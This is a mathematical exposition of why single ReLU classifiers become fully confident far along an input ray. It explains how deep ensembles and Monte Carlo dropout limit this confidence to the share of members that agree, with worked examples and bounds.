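# Confidence of averaged ReLU ensembles and dropout samples far along an input ray

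## Confidence, ensembles and dropout in a ReLU classifier

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Most neural-network classifiers also give each class a probability, and users often treat the largest probability as a measure of how far to trust the prediction. This is risky for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design, because on an input far from anything in the training data they can put almost all of their probability on a single class. Engineers often try to fix this by averaging over several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or over several versions of one network with randomly chosen units removed (Monte Carlo dropout). Both methods often help on benchmark data. In an idealised case, elementary mathematics is enough to work out how much they can help very far from the training data.

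### From an input to a confidence

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, starting from the input x, a list of numbers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and adds a constant, the bias. In a ReLU network, each unit in the hidden layers (those between the input and the output) then applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer omits this step and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each of the K classes.

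A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, three hidden units and three classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input x = (1, 2), the three weighted sums are 2, 1 and −1, so the hidden values are 2, 1 and 0. If the last layer copies them, the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ are also 2, 1 and 0.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

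pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives class probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would therefore give the same probabilities.

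The predicted class is the argmax, the class with the largest logit and also the largest probability, because the exponential preserves order. The confidence is that probability, 0.665 in the example. It is at least 1/K, since K probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all be smaller than 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal.

Confidence here means the largest class probability. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used this definition in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and it has become standard, but whether this number deserves any trust is disputed. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence, although a model can be uncertain despite a high softmax value. They gave the example of a point far from the training data that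 a single fitted function assigns to class 1 with probability 1, even though many other functions that fit the data equally well would disagree there.

### Averaging over networks and over dropout passes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble by training one architecture M times on the full training set, each time with different random initial weights and a different random order of examples. To classify an input, they apply the softmax to the logits of each network, or member, and take the unweighted average of the M probability vectors. They recommend M = 5 as a default and optionally train on inputs slightly perturbed to raise the loss. They also tried giving each member its own random resample of the data, a classical way of making ensembles diverse, but performance got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with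 more data.

Suppose a second member gives logits of 0, 1 and 0 for the input worked above. Its probabilities are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, so it predicts class 2 with confidence 0.576. Averaging these with the first member's probabilities gives 0.439, 0.410 and 0.151. The ensemble therefore predicts class 1 with confidence 0.439, which is lower than either member's confidence. Averaging probabilities never raises the ensemble's confidence above the mean of the members' confidences, because no member gives the winning class more than that member's largest probability. The ensemble's confidence equals that mean when every member gives its highest probability to the same class.

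An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and storage of one. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that five remains common practice, with diminishing returns beyond it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the share of wrong top predictions fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

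Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one trained network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each step, which discourages units from depending too closely on one another. Engineers ordinarily turn it off after training and scale the weights down to compensate for the extra active units. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. For each input, they draw a random mask (the pattern of units to switch off) and run the network. They repeat this with new masks and average the results. The method doesn't change training, and the passes can run in parallel.

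Gal and Ghahramani justified dropout sampling on Bayesian grounds. They showed that training with dropout approximates inference in a probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process, so sampling masks is roughly equivalent to sampling plausible settings of the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found it more convincing to interpret dropout as averaging over an ensemble whose members share parameters, at least when the dropout rate has not been tuned to the training data. This simpler interpretation is enough for a calculation about confidence, and M can count either dropout passes or separately trained networks (Gal and Ghahramani write T for the number of passes). Ulmer and Cinà (2020) also treat both methods together in *Know Your Limits*, and call each network that contributes to the average an "instance".

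Papers differ in where they apply dropout and how they define its probability, which matters when comparing them. Gal and Ghahramani's theory assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but in their own experiment with handwritten digits they applied it only before the last fully connected layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), which compares methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, similarly uses one dropout layer, at a rate of 0.5, before the final linear layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. It averages the softmax outputs of 20 passes. With this placement, everything before the dropout layer is identical in every pass. Gal and Ghahramani use p for the probability of keeping a unit, whereas a "dropout rate" usually means the probability of removing one, so the two are equal only at 0.5.

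Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran each of the 12 resulting images through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. For an image in the middle of the sequence, the softmax value of the predicted class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the dropout mask, a spread that a single pass would not have shown.

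How much either method helps on unfamiliar inputs is partly an empirical question. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no class was correct. As M grew, the ensemble's probabilities spread out over the classes much faster than those from Monte Carlo dropout, which remained highly confident about some of the letters. A decade later, ensembles still have an advantage, but it depends on the task. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. A single network was highly competitive at picking out predictions likely to be wrong, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at separating ImageNet photographs from images of a very different kind. The score for the second task depends only on whether unfamiliar images tend to rank as more uncertain than familiar ones, so a method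 can do well on it while still giving unfamiliar images far too much confidence.

### Moving an input away from the data

An input ray gives a controlled way to move away from the training data and study the classifier's confidence. For a nonzero input x, the ray is the set of points αx with α ≥ 0, which starts at the origin and passes through x at α = 1. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) assumes that the data lie around the origin, which can be arranged by centring and rescaling the inputs. Under that assumption, αx is far from the data when α is large.

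For the small network above, the ray through (1, 2) gives the following.

| α | Input | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 5, 2, 0 | 0.946 |
| 4 | (4, 8) | 11, 4, 0 | 0.999 |

The confidence starts at its minimum of one third and is within 0.001 of 1 by α = 4. This behavior is not specific to these weights. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, the confidence of a single ReLU network tends to 1 along almost every ray.

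The limiting confidence is the value that the confidence approaches as α goes to infinity. Researchers study it because it replaces the vague phrase "far from the training data" with something they can calculate, whereas people could dispute whether any finite distance is far enough. Ulmer and Cinà also scale their inputs to simulate a shift away from the training data, though they enlarge one feature at a time. They state the natural expectation that a reliable model should become steadily more uncertain as a point moves further out.

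Kristiadi and colleagues say that a K-class model should ideally give every class the same probability far from the data, so its confidence should approach 1/K. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks do this. Each logit in these networks is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. The bumps die away with distance, so far from the data all the logits are close to zero and the softmax spreads the probability almost evenly.

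A confidence of 1/K may not always be the right target. If the true class depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive, then x and 1000x belong to the same class, and a model that stays certain all the way out is correct. A network could plausibly learn such a rule. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a result by Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks fail to extrapolate most nonlinear relationships but do learn linear ones if the training data are diverse enough. The reason to aim for 1/K is caution when nobody has checked that the learned pattern continues, as is usual far from the data.

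The ray is a test case that poorly describes the inputs most classifiers receive. Pixel values in an image have a fixed range, so doubling them soon produces something that is no longer a valid image, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Other inputs have no such limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a date. They train on data from 2005 to 2008 and test on data from as late as 2025, so the date goes beyond its training range. But the scan stays roughly where it was, and the gap in dates is a matter of years. From a result about infinite α alone, such a user can learn which way the confidence is heading, but not how high it is at any particular distance.

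Far along an input ray, the confidence of a single network tends to 1, the worst possible limit. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout instead average the predictions of M networks, and the limiting confidence of the average lies between 1/K and 1. Its value depends on the share of members that favour the same class there. Adding members therefore doesn't necessarily lower it, and if a hundred members all agree, the limit is still 1.

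## Why one ReLU network becomes certain along a ray

The table in the previous section follows from a short formula. At x = (1, 2), the first two hidden units of the small network are active, meaning that their weighted sums are positive, and the third is off. While this pattern holds, the first two ReLUs simply copy their weighted sums and the third outputs zero, so the logits are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, z₃ = 0

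Along the ray the input is (α, 2α), and the logits are 3α − 1, α and 0. The first logit grows faster than the second by 2 per unit of α, and the softmax exponentiates their difference. The proof by Hein and colleagues extends this calculation to ReLU networks of any size.

### A fixed pattern of active units makes the network affine

An affine function f(x) = Vx + a multiplies its input x by a matrix V and adds a constant vector a. In a classifier, V has one row per class and one column per input feature. For the small network at (1, 2), the rows of V are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and a is (−1, 0, 0).

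Deeper networks work the same way. Take one with three layers of weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ and biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. Record which units are active in each hidden layer with a diagonal matrix, D₁ or D₂, that has a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every other. For any input with this pattern, multiplying by D has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, multiplies out the brackets for this case, which gives

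V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Each entry of V is the rate at which one logit changes with one input feature. The network is nonlinear only because D₁ and D₂ depend on x.

Many standard layers fit this description. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are already linear. Max pooling outputs one of its inputs, so it is linear once we know which one. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so D has that constant where it had zeros. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) uses the term "ReLU network" this broadly. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by their own mean and spread, does not fit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that adding it once changes how a network behaves far from the data.

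The inputs that share one pattern form a linear region. If the pattern in the earlier layers is fixed, the sign of an affine function of x determines whether a unit is active, so each hidden unit confines the region to one side of a flat boundary. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. This makes it convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. N units have at most 2ᴺ patterns, so there are finitely many regions. In the small network, the boundaries x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cut the plane into four regions that all extend to infinity.

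More training data does not raise the maximum number of regions. *Exactness at Inference* illustrates this with networks that have one input and one hidden layer of twelve units, which can bend in at most twelve places. As the number of training points on the curve x² grew from 5 to 150, the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The error fell about eightfold, mostly because training had put the bends in better places.

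### Every ray ends in one region

Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues states that for any x there is a scale beyond which αx stays in a single region. The proof uses the fact that each region is convex. If the ray left a region and later came back, it would contain a point outside the region between two points inside it, which convexity rules out. So the ray passes through each region at most once. With R regions, it changes region at most R − 1 times and then stays in the last one it reaches. A ray that runs exactly along a boundary causes no difficulty, since the network is continuous and the affine formulas on the two sides agree there.

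Kristiadi and colleagues call the region where the ray ends up an "outer linear region", or outer region for short. In the small network, the ray through (1, 2) enters its outer region at α = 1/3, where the first hidden unit becomes active. Before that point the logits are 0, α and 0, so the network predicts class 2. Its prediction changes to class 1 at α = 1/2. The confidence rises from 0.333 at the origin to 0.411 at α = 1/3, falls to 0.384 at α = 1/2 and then climbs towards 1. The lemma therefore does not imply that confidence rises steadily, and the network may predict a different class far away than it does near the data.

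### Logits with different slopes give a one-hot softmax

Inside the outer region, each logit is a straight line in α:

zₖ(αx) = αsₖ + aₖ, where sₖ = vₖ · x

Here vₖ is the row of V for class k, and sₖ is that class's slope. The slope gap g is the largest slope minus the second largest. On the ray through (1, 2), the slopes are 3, 1 and 0, so g = 2.

The slopes are easy to compute without finding the outer region. Far along the ray, the weighted sum entering a unit has the form αs + c for some constant c, so the output of the ReLU grows at the rate max(0, s) whatever c is. Applying this layer by layer shows that the slopes are the outputs of the same network at x with all its biases set to zero. For the small network at (1, 2), dropping the −1 gives the correct slopes, 3, 1 and 0. Similarly, *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves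 that when a network has random weights and the input's norm is large enough, the gradient is with high probability very close to that of the network without biases.

Now let c stand for the class with the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_c) gives

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σₖ≠c exp(−α(s_c − sₖ) + aₖ − a_c))

Every difference s_c − sₖ is positive, so as α grows each exponential shrinks to zero and the probabilities tend to a one-hot vector with p_c = 1. This limit depends only on the differences between slopes. With slopes of −1, −2 and −3, for example, the network becomes certain of the first class even though every logit goes to minus infinity.

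This is the argument behind Theorem 3.1. Hein and colleagues assume that V has no two identical rows in any region, and conclude that for almost every x, the probability of some class tends to 1 along the ray. They assume nothing about what the network learned or how well it performs. The theorem doesn't imply that the winning class is right, since the training data may constrain V only weakly in the outer region.

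### Where the limit is below 1

If two classes have identical rows of V, their logits differ by the same constant throughout the region. If they also share the largest slope, that constant determines the limiting confidence. For example, logits of 2α + 1, 2α and 0 give a limiting confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731.

Hein and colleagues find identical rows hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they note that such rows would invalidate the result only in the region where they occur. Requiring that no two rows be identical is also stronger than necessary. Where the first two units of the small network are off and the third is on, the logits are 0, 0 and x₁ − x₂, so classes 1 and 2 have identical rows. Class 3 alone has the largest slope, so its probability still tends to 1.

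In the extreme case, every row of V is zero and the output is constant. This happens, for instance, when all the units of some hidden layer are off throughout the region. The logits then depend only on biases, so the confidence is the same at every distance. If the last hidden layer is off and the last-layer biases are 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is always 0.665. The confidence in such a region does not approach 1, but it does not fall toward 1/K either. Making the rows of V identical in every unbounded region would remove the overconfidence, but Hein and colleagues say it is completely open how to enforce this in training.

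Two classes can also tie on a single ray even if their rows differ. In the small network, classes 1 and 2 have equal slopes when x₁ = 0 and x₂ is positive. On the ray through (0, 1) the logits are α − 1, α and 0, so the limit is again 0.731. Rays like this make up a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one. This is why the theorem holds for "almost every" x.

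Confidence can approach 1 much more slowly along a ray whose two largest slopes are nearly tied. The ray through (0.01, 1) has slopes of 1.01, 0.99 and 0, so the top two differ by only 0.02. Class 1 does not overtake class 2 until α = 50, and the confidence first reaches 0.999 at about α = 395, compared with α = 3.96 on the ray through (1, 2). The confidence tends to 1 along both rays, but it could differ greatly between them at any distance a user is likely to encounter.

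### The distance at which confidence saturates

The formula for p_c also gives a rate. Let b be the largest of the bias differences aₖ − a_c. Each of the K − 1 exponentials is at most exp(−αg + b), so 1 − p_c is at most K − 1 times that. The confidence is therefore at least 1 − ε once the ray is in its outer region and

αg ≥ log((K − 1)/ε) + b

where log is the natural logarithm. In the other direction, the term for the runner-up alone keeps the confidence below 1 − ε until αg reaches about log(1/ε) plus the runner-up's own bias difference.

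The required distance α depends far more on the slope gap g than on the number of classes. Halving the gap doubles the distance, while the number of classes enters only through a logarithm. For ε = 0.001 and no biases, the bound requires αg to be 7.6 with three classes, 9.1 with ten and 13.8 with a thousand.

For example, with logits of 2α, α and 0, the gap is 1, there are no biases, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−α) + e^(−2α)). The confidence is 0.665 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Doubling α from 5 to 10 roughly squares the shortfall from 1, reducing it from 0.0067 to 0.000045. The confidence reaches 0.999 at α = 6.91, before the bound of 7.6, because the third class is negligible by then.

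Hein and colleagues measured this distance in trained image classifiers. They drew images of uniform random noise, multiplied each by a growing α, and recorded the smallest α at which the network gave 99.9% confidence. By then the scaled noise was usually no longer a valid image. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained with their own method, ACET, which teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on noise images and on the small perturbation of each noise image that raises its confidence most. The table gives the median α over 10,000 trials.

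| Training data | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The ordinary networks were already trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. The figures agree with the theorem, since scaling the input could always produce high confidence, but the distance required varied widely. If we ignore biases, the MNIST figure for ACET implies a slope gap of a few times 10⁻¹⁵ on a typical noise image, so the network's output there is practically flat. On CIFAR-100 the same training made no difference to the median. The rate formula may be unreliable for the ordinary MNIST network, whose distance was only 1.5, because many of the rays may not have reached their outer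 region at that scale.

### Why a temperature only delays the limit

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Engineers usually choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data.

Dividing the logits by T divides every slope by T as well. The slope gap becomes g/T, which is still positive, so the limit is still 1. Without biases, the network simply needs T times the distance to reach the same confidence. For logits of 2α, α and 0:

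| α | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.506 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.665 |
| 50 | above 0.99999 | 0.993 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

The temperature that delays certainty also lowers confidence near the data. At α = 1, a temperature of 10 leaves the confidence barely above one third, the value a network with no information would give. T would have to grow in proportion to α to hold the confidence below 1 at every distance, so it would no longer be a single number chosen after training.

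Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the softmax scores alone can solve the problem. A classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low will still answer far along the ray. They add that a detection method combining temperature scaling with a small change to the input does not help either, since its first step moves the input in the direction that raises confidence. They attribute the problem to the architecture rather than the softmax, which is the correct function for turning logits into probabilities when a network trains on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification.

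### Radial basis functions and the opposite limit

The confidence of a radial basis function network tends to 1/K instead, and Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a distance at which it is close to that value. With one bump for each training point xₗ, the logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The constant γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. No bump is then higher than exp(−γr²), so the logits of any two classes differ by at most A exp(−γr²), where A is the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

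r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this requires a distance of about 2.64. Making A a hundred times larger raises the distance only to 3.40, because the bumps decay quickly.

A hidden ReLU unit with nonzero input weights is active on a whole half-space, and its output grows as the input moves deeper into it, whereas a bump is close to zero except near its centre. The theorem uses distance from the nearest training point, so it applies in every direction and doesn't depend on where the origin is. The scale α instead gives distance from the origin in multiples of x.

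Hein and colleagues described finding neural networks with this kind of guarantee as a very important open problem. One later paper, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), joins a classifier to a second ReLU network, a binary discriminator, and proves that the combination becomes less confident far from the training data. The guarantee requires the discriminator's last activation to be an ordinary ReLU, because a leaky ReLU does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

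### Scaling a single feature

In a table of measurements, it is easier to imagine one wrong value, such as a weight in grams in a column of kilograms, than an error that multiplies the whole input by α. Ulmer and Cinà therefore multiply one feature, x_d, by a growing α and leave the others alone. This moves the input along a straight line parallel to one axis. The convexity argument works for any straight line, so the input again ends up in a single region (their Lemma 2).

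In that region the logit of class k is αvₖ_d x_d plus a constant, and the constant includes the contributions of all the other features. The slopes are now proportional to column d of V. Proposition 2 states that if V has no zero entries and column d has no duplicate entries, the probability of one class tends to 1. If x_d is positive, the winner is the class with the largest entry in the column, and if x_d is negative it is the class with the smallest. (If x_d is zero, scaling it does nothing.)

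As with Theorem 3.1, the argument only needs one class to have a larger slope than all the others, but this condition fails more easily when a single feature is scaled. Ulmer and Cinà mention a column whose entries are all equal. Scaling that feature moves every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. In the small network, scaling either feature alone leaves two classes tied for the largest slope, so the confidence tends to a limit below 1. Starting from (1, 2) and scaling only x₂ gives logits of 2α, 2α − 1 and 0, and the confidence tends to 0.731. Scaling only x₁ gives α + 1, 0 and α − 2 once α is above 2, and the limit is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.953. Scaling both features together gave a limit of 1.

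The geometric reason is that the boundaries separating class 1 from the other two classes in the small network run parallel to the axes. In the region around (1, 2), classes 1 and 2 have equal logits on the line x₁ = 1/2, and increasing x₂ keeps the input at the same distance from this line. Ulmer and Cinà discuss boundaries parallel to an axis as the main way in which their assumption can fail. In a network trained on synthetic data with two features, they found that it failed, with at least one zero entry in V, at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one region. They expect failures to be rare in general, and they use the same assumption to prove that averages over several networks also settle at a fixed level of uncertainty. Ordinary training is unlikely to make two entries of a column exactly equal, but it may well leave them nearly equal. The slope gap is then so small that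 the feature may have to be scaled very far before the confidence approaches its limit.

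## Averaging probabilities: the limit is the share of members that agree

Along almost every ray, each ensemble member's probability for one class approaches 1, but that class can differ between members. When the members' probabilities are averaged, the limiting confidence is therefore the largest share of members that agree on a class.

### From one-hot vectors to vote shares

Take an input x and M ReLU networks with the same classes and different weights. The ray through x reaches the outer region of each network at a different scale. For the small network and x = (1, 2) that scale was 1/3, and for another member it could be 50. Since M is finite, one of these thresholds is the largest. Beyond it, every member's logits are straight lines in α:

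zₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(αx) = αsₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ + aₖ⁽ᵐ⁾, for m = 1, …, M

Suppose that in every member one class has a larger slope than all the others, and call that class the member's vote. As Hein and colleagues proved for a single network, the member's softmax output then tends to a one-hot vector with its 1 at the vote. The ensemble's probability for class c is the mean of M numbers, each of which tends to 0 or 1. The limit of a finite mean is the mean of the limits, so

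p̄_c(αx) → v_c = (number of members whose vote is c) / M

This fraction is the vote share of class c, and the limiting confidence is the largest vote share. Far enough out, averaging probabilities therefore amounts to a plurality vote. A member with a slope gap of 6 counts as much as one with a gap of 0.5, and the biases have no effect.

Each member's own confidence tends to 1, so if the ensemble's limiting confidence is below 1, the shortfall comes entirely from members choosing different classes.

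The result holds for almost every x, under the same condition on V as for one network, because the inputs whose rays produce a tie in any of the M members still form a set of measure zero. If a member ties, the limit of the averaged probabilities is still the mean of the members' limits, but that member's probability is split among the tied classes. For example, a member with logits 2α + 1, 2α and 0 adds 0.731/M to the first class and 0.269/M to the second in the limit. A member whose output is constant in its outer region adds the same probabilities throughout that region. If four of five members put a limiting probability of 1 on class A and the fifth always gives each of three classes one third, the limiting confidence is (4 + 1/3)/5, or 0.867.

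### Five members and three classes

The following ensemble has no biases, so each logit is α times its slope.

| Member | Slope of A | Slope of B | Slope of C | Vote | Slope gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | A | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | B | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | B | 3 |

Three members vote for A and two for B, so the averaged probabilities tend to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At finite distances they are as follows.

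| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.524 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.59999 | 0.40001 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

At α = 1 the ensemble predicts B, even though A has the largest logit in three of the five members. Members 4 and 5 already assign probabilities of 0.995 and 0.936 to B, whereas members 1, 2 and 3 assign only 0.665, 0.844 and 0.547 to A. The prediction changes to A at about α = 1.71, where the confidence is about 0.49, and the confidence then rises towards 0.6.

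The rate at which the averaged probability approaches its limit follows from the rate for single networks. Let εₘ be 1 minus the probability that member m gives to its own vote. Members that vote for class c give it probability 1 − εₘ, and the others give it at most εₘ. The averaged probability of c therefore differs from v_c by at most the mean of the εₘ. In the outer region, each εₘ shrinks like exp(−αgₘ), where gₘ is that member's slope gap, so the member with the smallest gap determines how far along the ray the average gets close to its limit. At α = 5 the ensemble's confidence is 0.0166 below its limit of 0.6, and member 3, with a gap of 0.5, accounts for 0.0153 of that. The confidence comes within 0.001 of its limit at about α = 10.6. If member 3 had slopes of 1.05, 1 and 0, the votes would be the same, but the confidence would not come that close until about α = 106.

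### Confidence above the vote share at finite distance

The confidence can exceed the largest vote share before it approaches the limit, because a member that eventually votes for another class may favour the winning class at smaller α. Suppose member 5 has a bias of 12 on its logit for A, so that its logits are α + 12, 4α and 0. Its vote is still B, but B overtakes A only at α = 4. At α = 3 this member gives A a probability of 0.953, and the ensemble's confidence in A is 0.742. The ensemble's confidence falls to 0.672 at α = 4 and 0.593 at α = 5, and then approaches 0.6 from below.

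This can happen without biases. Take two members and two classes, with slopes of (10, 0) in one member and (0, 0.1) in the other. The votes are split, so the limiting confidence is 0.5. At α = 1, the first member gives the first class a probability of almost 1 and the second gives it 0.475, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.737. It is still 0.634 at α = 10. Disagreement in the limit therefore does not imply that the ensemble's confidence is close to 0.5 at the distance of a real input.

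The vote share isn't a lower bound either, since the value at α = 1 in the unmodified example is 0.524. The only lower bound that holds at every distance is 1/K.

### The smallest limit that M members allow

If M members vote over K classes, some class gets at least ⌈M/K⌉ votes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The limiting confidence is therefore at least ⌈M/K⌉/M. With five members and ten classes, this lower bound is 0.2, twice the ideal value of 1/K. With five members and the thousand classes of ImageNet, the bound is still 0.2, but the ideal value is 0.001.

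This floor exists because each member's output becomes one-hot. The average of five one-hot vectors can put probability on at most five classes. With M members and K classes, the limit can equal 1/K only when M is a multiple of K and the votes are split evenly. With two classes and five members the floor is 0.6, and a sixth member lowers it to 0.5. A limiting confidence of 0.01 requires at least a hundred members, however many classes there are.

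The floor is the best case. In the worst case, all members agree on one class and the limiting confidence is 1, the same as for a single network. For a five-member ensemble, the limiting confidence along almost every ray is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

### How often the members are unanimous

Let π_c be the probability that a randomly trained member has its largest slope on class c along a given ray. The architecture, the training data and the training procedure together determine π_c. Once the training data are fixed, separate training runs with independent random seeds give independent votes, so the probability that all M members agree is

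Σ_c π_c^M

With two classes, this depends only on the probability π of the more likely one.

| π | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Even if one training run in ten predicts a different class in the limit, a five-member ensemble has a limiting confidence of 1 more often than not. Larger ensembles are less likely to be unanimous, but one disagreeing member out of twenty lowers the limiting confidence only to 0.95.

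Adding members cannot bring the expected limiting confidence below the largest π_c. Each vote share v_c has expected value π_c for any ensemble size M, and the expected value of the largest of several random quantities is at least the largest of their expected values. As M grows, the vote shares converge to the π_c, so the limiting confidence converges to the largest π_c.

For two classes and five members, the expected limiting confidence is 0.902 at π = 0.9 and 0.746 at π = 0.7. An infinite ensemble would lower these to 0.9 and 0.7, so on average five members achieve nearly all of the reduction that averaging can offer on such a ray. Any one ensemble of five will be further from the infinite-ensemble value. At π = 0.9, its limiting confidence is 1 with probability 0.59, 0.8 with probability 0.33 and 0.6 with probability 0.08.

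Adding a member can also raise the limit on a particular ray. If a sixth member joins the worked example and votes for A, the limiting confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.667. But adding a member never raises the limit averaged over random training runs. This is because the vote shares of M members are the average of the vote shares of the M ensembles formed by leaving one member out, and the largest entry of an average of vectors is at most the average of their largest entries.

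Low limits are uncommon even when each member chooses a class at random. With ten equally likely classes, a five-member ensemble reaches its lowest possible limit of 0.2 only if all five votes differ, which has a probability of 0.30.

### Ulmer and Cinà's theorem on four uncertainty scores

Confidence is only one way to turn the outputs of several networks into a measure of uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà prove a result about four of them:

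- The maximum softmax probability is the confidence.
- The class variance is the variance of each class's probability across the members, averaged over the classes.
- The predictive entropy is −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c, calculated from the averaged probabilities. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when the classes are equal.
- The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the mean of the members' own entropies. Its purpose is to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from not knowing which network is right and that more data could reduce.

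Like Proposition 2, their Theorem 1 concerns scaling up a single feature. If no member's V has a zero entry in the region where the input ends up, each of the four scores converges to a fixed value.

In the proof, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity when V has no zero entries, and according to Proposition 1, the gradient of every class probability with respect to the input then tends to zero. Lemma 4 extends this to averages. The gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, and its length is at most the mean of their lengths, so if each member's gradient vanishes, the gradient of the averaged probability does too. The chain rule then reduces the class variance, the entropy and the mutual information to these two cases.

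This proof has two gaps. First, a vanishing gradient doesn't guarantee that a quantity converges. The derivative of (1 + sin(log α))/2 tends to zero, but the function keeps oscillating between 0 and 1. Second, the stated assumption isn't quite enough to make the gradient vanish. The proof treats the softmax as saturated whenever a logit goes to infinity, but two logits can go to infinity together. Suppose the rows of V are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), with biases of −1, 0 and 0, so no entry of V is zero. Multiplying the second feature of (1, 2) by α gives logits of 2α, 2α − 1 and α + 0.5. The probability of class 1 then tends to 0.731, and its derivative with respect to the first feature tends to 0.393.

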